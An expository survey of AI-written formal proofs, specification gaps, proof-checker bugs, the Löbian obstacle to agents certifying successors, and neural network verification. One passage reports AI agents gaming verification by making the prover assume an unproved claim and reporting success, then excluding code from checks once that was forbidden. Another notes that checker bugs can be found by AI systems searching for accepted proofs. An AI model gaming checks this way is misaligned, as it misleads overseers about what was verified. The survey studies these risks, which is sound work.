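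The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code fails to meet its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

### Proofs written by AI

AI agents are greatly reducing the human work needed for proofs like this. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption routines and a messaging program. Philipp gave high-level direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code or proofs. Supervision took about six hours for one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Based on this one comparison, and allowing for other review and preparation, Philipp estimates that supervision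 took 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand.

Other projects were much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines, about 900 times that of the first seL4 proof. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes how agents at Google DeepMind wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core encryption of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

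The length of a proof is a poor guide to what it establishes. The proof software checked 49,280 conditions for Philipp's collection, but for most of the modules these checks showed only that the code was free of errors such as writing outside an array, not that it encrypted anything correctly.

*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured how well AI agents can prove that existing programs are fully correct. Li and Wang collected 159 Rust programs and wrote a specification for each by hand. A tool translated the programs into Lean, and eight agents tried to prove that the programs met their specifications, usually with a limit of 100 tool calls per program. A separate checker rejected any proof that changed the specification or added unapproved assumptions.

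Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.0% of the programs. GPT-6 Sol came second with 18.9%, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 3.8%. Opus 5.5 solved 89.2% of the smaller everyday programs and 50.0% of the larger ones, whose specifications often involve known mathematical theorems. The table shows Opus 5.5's results for each kind of program.

| Kind of program | Programs | Solved by Opus 5.5 | Average lines of Rust | Average lines of specification |
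|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number arithmetic | 10 | 10 | 30 | 22 |
| Tensors (tables with any number of dimensions) | 5 | 5 | 40 | 76 |
| Arrays | 15 | 14 | 68 | 43 |
| Cryptography | 10 | 9 | 109 | 38 |
| Data structures | 20 | 16 | 316 | 101 |
| Text | 25 | 19 | 219 | 106 |
| Dynamic programming (reusing answers to smaller problems) | 20 | 14 | 94 | 70 |
| Matrices | 20 | 12 | 186 | 83 |
| Graphs (networks of points and links) | 34 | 17 | 211 | 134 |
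| All | 159 | 116 | 171 | 87 |

Loops and invariants are difficult for AI agents too. In Opus 5.5's successful proofs, the largest tenth of the theorems contained 48.5% of the proof steps, and most of these theorems were about loops, recursion or invariants. Agents also struggled to find the right facts in the translation tool's library. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a general guide with useful facts and templates for loop proofs, it solved 34 of the 142 programs it had previously failed on. None of the 34 were graph programs, so the guide didn't solve the harder problem of reasoning about complicated structures.

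Writing both the program and the proof is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 collections of related modules, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent satisfied every specification in 27 collections. Agents sometimes made the task easier by writing a simpler program that met the same specifications. But on the harder collections, they often broke proofs elsewhere when they changed one piece of code.

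### Specifications that are too weak

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but recent mistakes support their argument.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a verified program that was supposed to find the largest number in a list. Its postcondition accepted any output that wasn't negative, so the program could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), AI models wrote specifications for programming problems. One specification was supposed to require pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but the model required only that the two numbers were not both even, which allows 3 and 6. Another model wrote a specification that rejected correct answers. Developers will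 probably notice that kind of mistake, because they won't be able to prove that a correct program meets the specification. If a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds, so developers have no reason to recheck the specification.

Automatic checks can help find some of these errors. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference program was wrong, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But this method can't expose a specification that is too weak, because many programs can meet it. To find weak specifications, Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking the program and trying to verify it again. If a program that always returns 0 still passes, the specification is too weak.

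A specification can also leave out something important without containing anything false. Lean (2026) presents a version of the compression library zlib that an AI system translated into Lean and verified. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The library also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which is better evidence that it does its job than the theorem alone.

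kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running the verified library more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The test found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of which was in the underlying software that every compiled Lean program uses.

Philipp found similar gaps. In a program for secure remote connections, an agent swapped the order of two items used to make encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified that order. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent program that followed the standard. Tests with known answers revealed that an encoding routine for the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM worked for the smallest version but not the larger ones.

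The agents also got around the checks. When one couldn't prove a claim, it added an instruction that made the proof software assume the claim, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, an agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. That was harder to prohibit because some parts, such as those that communicate with the network, do have to be excluded.

### When the checker is wrong

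Like Necula's scheme, Lean lets people accept a proof without trusting whoever produced it. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, and anyone can write another kernel to check the same proofs again. This matters more when AI systems write millions of lines that nobody will read.

In July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it, according to Openwall (2026). Three days later, a researcher traced it to a bug in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another Lean bug, now fixed, that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) concludes that Lean code from an AI system is valuable evidence, but that people should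 run certain tests before relying on it.

An honest author is very unlikely to prove a false theorem by accidentally hitting such a bug, so these cases don't make machine-checked proofs unreliable in general. But an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find one of these bugs, so people should check its proofs more carefully than a colleague's.

### Does a proof only move the trust?

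One objection is that a proof only moves trust from the program to the specification and the model of the world. If either is wrong, a program proved correct can be wrong in the same way. The bugs in this section largely support this objection.

The usual reply is that specifications are shorter and easier to inspect than programs. When both are written in the same notation, seL4's specification is a third as long as its C code. In AutoSpec, the specifications average 87 lines and the programs 171, although a line of Lean isn't equivalent to a line of Rust. But the specifications for tensor programs are nearly twice as long as the programs. People can also reuse specifications. Once they have checked what "sorted permutation" means, they can use it for every sorting program.

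A proof also adds a second check on the program. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a mistake can survive in verified code only if the specification or the proof software is also wrong in a way that hides it. That is unlikely if different people wrote the program and the specification, but more likely if one AI agent wrote both from the same misunderstanding. Philipp gives a similar warning about agents that write their own tests. In AutoSpec, people wrote the specifications, which avoided this danger.

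The reply is much weaker when the property depends on the outside world. For the payment loop, anyone can check the postcondition in a minute. To prove that an AI agent will never pay a fraudulent invoice, somebody would have to define fraud precisely and model how suppliers, banks and criminals behave. That specification would be long and hard to inspect. A spending limit is much easier to specify, and a filter like the one Jilk proposed could enforce it, but the filter would not stop a fraudulent payment below the limit.

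## Can an agent certify a successor smarter than itself?

An agent can certify a smarter successor if it makes stronger logical assumptions than the successor does, or if a fixed checker must approve the successor's reasoning before the successor acts on it. The agent can't certify the successor by arguing that they both reason the same way and that this reasoning is sound. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem rules out that argument for any consistent agent that relies on formal proof.

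### Approving actions that nobody can list

An agent can't predict everything a smarter successor will do (Vinge's principle), so it has to approve the successor's design from general facts about that design. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013, and researchers at MIRI call the reasoning it requires Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* notes that an agent deciding whether to think for another minute needs this reasoning too, since it doesn't yet know what it will think.

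The article's rule for such reasoning is to mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every" and "there is". "For every action the successor takes, that action is safe" follows the rule, and covers actions the builder has never thought of. "The successor will sell the shares on Monday, and that is safe" breaks it by naming a particular action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that backwards induction, a standard method in game theory, breaks the rule because it works out what the later agent would do in each situation. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced their 2015 paper on Vingean reflection, the usual theory of maximising expected utility also breaks the rule. Soares and Fallenstein use formal proofs to model agents' abstract reasoning because they know of no better model, though they doubt that real agents will rely on proofs alone.

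*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A suggester proposes an action and a proof that it is at least as good as some default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the suggester, as with proof-carrying code. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

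Now suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a successor that has the same design but a much better suggester. It might argue like this:

1. The successor's code shows that, whatever the situation, it will either take the default or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So, for every action the successor takes, that action is at least as good as the default.

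The argument follows the rule about quantifiers, and the agent can establish the first step by reading the code, but the second step is the problem.

### Löb's theorem

The agent writes its proofs in a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of deduction. T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. If the successor also uses T, the second step requires the agent to prove "if T proves P, then P" in T for every statement P about how good an action is.

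By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can prove P itself. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster state the theorem for Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, and it also holds for stronger systems. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as the program G did in the halting problem. L is the sentence "if T proves L, then P". The proof starts by assuming that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

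1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
2. T can carry out that reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Joining this to the supposition, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. But that sentence is L, so T has now proved L.
5. By the first step, T proves P.

An agent that could complete the second step of its argument for every possible action could therefore prove that every action, including blowing up the building, is at least as good as the default. The problem is worse if the agent asserts that T is reliable about all statements. When P is "0 = 1", the statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, and by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this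 kind can prove its own consistency.

Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. At least by this argument, an agent that uses a consistent system can't approve a successor that uses the same system, even if the successor is plainly an improvement.

The obstacle arises only when the successor relies on proofs to choose its actions. If the rule is never to pay out more than the account holds, the successor can check each payment against the balance, and its builder can prove from the code that it will. But few things people want from a capable agent are so easy to compute.

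### A button that nobody presses

An agent that simply assumes its successor is reliable may never achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. Because it trusts its later self, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

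This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, can't reason this way because it can't assume that its later proofs are true, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents procrastination, so a good solution has to let the agent approve sensible successors without letting it put things off forever. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* likewise describes a dilemma in which the strongest fixes are inconsistent and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

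### Successors with weaker logic

The simplest fix is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. All these systems are consistent if a standard assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because "whatever T₆ proves is true" is an axiom of T₇.

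The successor can be smarter in most ways. It might search for proofs a million times faster than its builder and find many that its builder never would. But because it uses T₆, it can't prove some things that T₇ proves, such as the consistency of T₆, and its own successor will have to use T₅. After seven replacements the agent is down to T₀ and can't approve another. Starting at a higher level only delays this. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, keeping the same code also counts as choosing a successor, so an agent that began at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and used up one level a second would run out in less than twelve days.

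Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a principle of this kind into HOL4, a working proof checker. It lets a user infer that a statement is true from the fact that it has a proof, but it requires an extra assumption about large infinite sets.

Another fix lets the successor find proofs but not act on them. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests making the successor a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent then checks each proof and never has to affirm that all the assistant's future proofs will be correct. This seems to me a better trade-off than it sounds, because checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. But the first agent must stay in charge and approve each action, which will be too slow for some jobs.

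Fallenstein also found an infinite series of sound systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable about a limited class of statements. Because the series never runs out, an agent can approve successors indefinitely. The permitted statements are claims that something holds at every time, where a computer could check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" is one example, if a computer can simulate the world. "Somebody will eventually press the button" is excluded because no amount of waiting could refute it. For goals that involve adding up rewards, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less weight, so that the total is finite and the comparison with the default has the right form. The agent then has to care when things happen, which rules out the button agent's goal, but I suspect most people would be happy to give up that goal.

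### Is the obstacle an artefact of formal logic?

Real agents, like people, act on evidence that falls short of proof, so the obstacle is arguably a limitation of a particular model and not of self-improving AI. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues, relatedly, that an agent must already believe its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this, or it would have no reason to act on any proof. That belief lies outside the logic and should extend to proofs by anyone else who uses the same logic.

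This works when the agent already has a proof. But to approve a successor in advance, the agent must use its belief as a premise in an argument about all the proofs the successor might find. Its reasoning then consists of the logic plus the belief, just as T₁ consists of T₀ plus an assumption about T₀. It can approve a successor that uses the logic alone, but it has no argument for approving one that also uses the belief, so each successor must again use a weaker system than the one before.

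Soares and Fallenstein answer the more general objection by noting that many of the same difficulties appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle, but Fallenstein found that the system suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The button agent's reasoning doesn't require a formal system, only enough confidence in what the agent will conclude later.

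Löb's proof needs only a sentence that can refer to itself and three rules: the reasoner can combine what it has established, it can recognise what it has established, and it knows that it can do so. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models in game theory and philosophy use, become inconsistent for the same reason once agents can form such sentences. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

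On the other side, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

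In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its reward depends only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. But an agent that has already worked out all its future actions isn't doing Vingean reflection. In the version they consider more realistic, the agent chooses each response separately and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. They prove the same result for this agent under several further assumptions.

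One of these excludes cases where the agent's choices aren't coordinated with each other. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round and ask again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it probably chose red in the other round, it will choose red, though it would do better if it could change how it decides.

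Another assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its best later choice at least as highly as if it had already found that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that if the estimate is too low by some amount, a self-modification can look better than leaving the code alone by at most that amount. The agent's errors still have to shrink towards zero as it learns.

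These theorems show that an agent has no reason to change itself, but not that it can approve a smarter successor. The agents in them already find whatever action is best by their own estimates, so a better reasoner would add little. A bounded reasoner has much more to gain from a smarter successor. Demski and colleagues hope to cover bounded reasoners with a version of logical induction. Logical induction comes to trust its own later beliefs, but they note that its early beliefs can be almost anything.

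### Self-modifications that carry proofs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it faces both the Löbian obstacle and a stranger problem. The machine can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better than its default of staying the same, because it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. For all it can prove, the unchanged machine might use a contradiction to "prove" that some action is best, and that action might happen to really be the best one.

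Amin (2026) argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that proof-carrying self-modification has become practical, because proof checkers now work at a large scale and language models can write both the modifications and the proofs. Amin's scheme has three parts. The substrate is the system to be changed. The proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate, ideally a small trusted program, checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change.

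In Amin's main example, the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change the interpreter's rules. The expression (+ 1 2) gives 3, while (2 3 4) has no value at first because 2 is not an operation. A proposed change makes a number in first position multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate admits this change, which comes with a Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, meaning that every expression that worked before still gives the same result. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6.

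The guarantee extends to changes nobody has foreseen. *lean-emerald*, Amin's shortened version of the interpreter, includes a proof that after any series of admitted changes, a program that worked on the original interpreter still gives the same value, as long as the program doesn't itself modify the interpreter.

The gate does not constrain expressions that had no value before, and all the new behaviour is in those expressions. In *lean-green*, a longer version, the gate would also admit a change that made (2 3 4) give 5, or anything else, because the old results would survive. A gate that preserves every old result also prevents the system from correcting an old mistake. Amin allows for other policies, such as requiring each change to meet a specification, but then somebody has to write a strong enough specification.

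Another of Amin's programs, *climber*, applies the scheme to logic. It starts with a very simple system of logic, and a language model proposes new axioms, each with a Lean proof that it is true. One axiom that can be added is that everything the original system proves is true. The enlarged system can then prove that the original is consistent, which the original provably cannot do. The successor's logic is therefore stronger than its predecessor's, unlike in the step from T₇ to T₆, where it is weaker.

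This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because Lean, which is far stronger than both systems, does the certifying. So far *climber* has taken only single steps in a toy logic, and taking more would require extra machinery. However many steps it takes, we would still have to trust Lean, which can't prove its own soundness if it is consistent. In Amin's interpreter, a program can change the gate's policy by passing through another gate one level up, but the Lean checker stays the same. A successor could replace that checker with a stronger one only if somebody accepted a new assumption without proof.

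Users also have to trust the software around the checker. No theorem covers the whole program that runs *lean-green*. That program passes the language model's text to Lean before the gate checks the proposed change, so a malicious command in the text could take effect before the check. The documentation describes this part as "not a security boundary".

The language model in these programs plays the same role as Fallenstein and Soares's suggester. It can be much smarter than the gate because the gate only has to certify the changes the model proposes to an interpreter, not the model itself. In *lean-emerald*, that interpreter is 323 lines of Lean, and the main proofs about it are roughly 2,500 lines. To certify a smarter language model in the same way, the proposer would have to prove something about what a neural network does.

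## Can a neural network's behaviour be worked out without running it?

Verification tools can prove what a small neural network will do on infinitely many inputs without running it on each one. Researchers can also estimate the average output of a network with random weights, sometimes with far less computation than sampling needs. Nobody can yet do either for a whole language model, so nobody can certify such a model as a successor the way Amin's gate certifies changes to an interpreter.

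A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple activation function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Training sets the weights, which make up nearly all of the network's parameters. Someone who has every parameter may still not know what the network will output for a given input.

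### Pushing bounds through the layers

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y). We want to prove that the output is never negative. The table shows three ways to calculate how low it could go.

| Method | Working | Lowest output allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | ReLU(x + y) is between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − y) is between 0 and 1 | −1 |
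| Linear bounds | ReLU(x − y) is at most (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is at least (x + 3y − 1)/2 | −0.5 |
| Splitting into cases | If x is at least y, the output is 2y; otherwise it is x + y | 0 |

As with the payment loop, ranges alone give a poor answer, in this case because both neurons depend on the same inputs. An output of −1 would require x + y to be 0 and x − y to be 1, which is impossible. Linear bounds keep track of x and y but replace the bend in ReLU with a straight line above it. Treating the two sides of the bend separately, called splitting, removes the bend and completes the proof.

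Splitting a neuron can double the number of cases, so splitting 50 neurons could produce 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. Practical tools therefore calculate linear bounds first, split only where the bounds are too loose, and drop each case as soon as they have proved it. This method is called branch and bound.

Bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose a network has no ReLUs, and its first layer replaces a and b, both between −1 and 1, with a + b and a − b. The next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those, which gives back a and b. A tool that tracks only ranges will calculate −2 to 2 after each of these layers, although the correct range after the second is −1 to 1. The calculated range doubles with every such pair of layers, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds would avoid this particular error,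 because the extra terms cancel. But they lose some precision at every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, and later layers can magnify that loss too.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

An annual competition tests how well software tools can verify a neural network's behaviour. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools. Each test had a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool had to prove the property or find an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

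| Networks | Parameters | Tests settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than their size suggests because they contain more kinds of nonlinear step than a plain ReLU network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the designers of the transformer test kept the networks narrow and only two or three layers deep. These networks classify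 only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, recorded proofs for all 200 transformer tests, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The designers had removed most of the transformer cases with known violations, so a tool that wrongly reported success would have been hard to catch on this test.

The properties are also narrow. For VGG16, each property is that the network will still classify one particular photograph correctly if some or all of its pixels change slightly. That covers an enormous number of possible images, but they all look much like the original, so a proof about one photograph of a dog doesn't extend to other photographs of dogs.

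Even these narrow proofs often fail. One network in the competition was trained to be easier to verify. It classified 85% of 10,000 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of them that small changes to the image would not alter the network's answer. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14%.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the language systems that overseers worry about. One of them was trained on data about whether chatbots admit to being machines. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The tools checked whether every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same correct classification. This was true for 418 boxes and false for 662. But the tools examined only the small network, so a proof covers a new rewording only if the language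 model places it inside the box. A violation may also be a point that no real sentence would produce.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including one from α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require any tool that reports that no violation exists to supply a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then not have to trust the tool, as with Lean proofs, but they would still have to allow for rounding. Many tools reason about exact numbers, while real networks run on rounded ones, so a property that only just holds in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs.

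### Shorter proofs from understanding

An overseer may want to know how often a network is right overall, not just near one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a minimum accuracy for very small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but if the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million inputs, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof treats many inputs together, using bounds on what each part of the network contributes. The accuracy it can guarantee is lower, because it has to assume the worst case for anything it doesn't calculate exactly.

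Understanding the network improves the trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. For example, if one part of the network picks out the largest number and another copies it to the output, a proof can treat the two parts separately instead of covering every combination. Gross and colleagues found such facts using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's parts produce its behaviour. More understanding gave them shorter proofs, and more faithful accounts of the network gave tighter bounds. They couldn't greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies to its output.

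*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A poor explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, which is useful because an explanation of a network can sound convincing and still be wrong. The paper also cites further work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

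The main obstacle to longer calculations is that small errors with no pattern build up. Suppose a proof approximates 100 quantities, each with an error of at most 0.01, and adds them up. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, leaving a total error of around 0.1 or less. But the proof must allow for all the errors having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. In a network with many layers, this difference can make the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might consider the typical case instead of the worst case, which would replace proof with estimation.

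### Can an estimate beat sampling?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), led by Paul Christiano, has built its programme around such estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from the difficulty of observing rare catastrophes by running a system on random inputs. Suppose a detector examines everything an AI system does and raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the detector will raise an alarm on one input in 10^18, so it would take about 10^18 random runs to see one alarm.

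Someone who knew the structure of the system could do far better. If they knew that the conditions were independent, they could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results:

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs in total. A million runs will contain only one case of each condition on average, so a reliable figure would need several times more, but still far fewer than 10^18. The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Knowing the structure well enough to use this estimate means having good reason to rule out such dependence.

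ARC conjectures that anyone with the right explanation of a network can always estimate its average output at least as well as by sampling, using the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so ε sets both the amount of computation and the accuracy. M_θ(c, x) denotes the output of a network with parameters θ, where the context c sets the question and x is the part of the input to average over.

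The principle then states that every type of network has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ. For every ε, three things must hold:

1. G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no worse than that of sampling:
   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
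3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

Without the random context, the explanation could simply state the average, and the estimator could repeat it.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. A network has 2^n possible inputs, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2^n, which is almost 0, because nothing in its analysis of the structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, but without that explanation the estimator will be badly wrong where sampling would have been right.

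Number theorists already make estimates of this kind. About one in 43 whole numbers near 4 × 10^18 is prime. If primes were scattered at random, an even number of that size would be the sum of two primes in roughly 10^15 different ways. This doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture, but unlike checking even numbers one by one, it gives a reason why nobody has found an exception and why nobody should expect one.

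ARC defends the principle by arguing that any pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and a crude analysis suggests that its output averages 0.5, but the true figure is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. Perhaps parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and so tend to agree, in which case the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs matter, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can try every combination. If there is time to try only half of them, the estimator will do little better than sampling, which is why the principle claims only that it can match sampling. ARC hopes to do much better in trained networks, which have far more structure.

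### Following averages through a network

ARC's methods summarise each layer's numbers with a few statistics, then calculate how the next layer changes those statistics. Mean propagation uses only each neuron's average value and treats the neurons as independent. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of neurons varies together, and models the layer as a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Cumulant propagation also tracks how groups of three or more neurons vary together.

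Cumulants are a series of statistics. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In the table, X, Y and Z are neurons that are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the next layer multiplies them together.

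| Next layer's value | True average | Estimate from averages | With covariances | With third-order cumulants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X·Y, with X and Y unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X·Y, with X and Y always equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X·Y·Z, with Z always equal to X·Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row follows from the rule that the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, here 0 × 0 + 1. In the last row, any two of the three neurons are unrelated, so every covariance is 0 and the pattern appears only when all three are considered together.

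The full method works like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. If these are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, each has average 0 and variance 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Where the network multiplies by weights and adds, calculate the new cumulants directly from the old ones.
3. Where it applies an activation function, approximate the function by the first few terms of a series and keep only cumulants up to some order K.
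4. At the last layer, read off the averages.

A higher K gives a better estimate but takes more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, a table of 65,536 variances and covariances, and a third-order table with almost 17 million entries.

### The result for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method can beat sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network like the one described above. The MLP in the paper had n neurons in every layer, random weights and random inputs from a normal distribution. The weights were fixed before the estimate began, so the task was to estimate the average output of one specific network, not of random networks in general.

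A single run takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling with 1/ε² runs takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a squared error of the same order in time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The basic version of the algorithm takes about as long as sampling, and the gain comes from storing the large tables of cumulants in compressed form. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a required squared error no larger than about 1/n².

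The theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width, so the researchers also ran experiments with ReLU networks. On networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output), their algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, the algorithms reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

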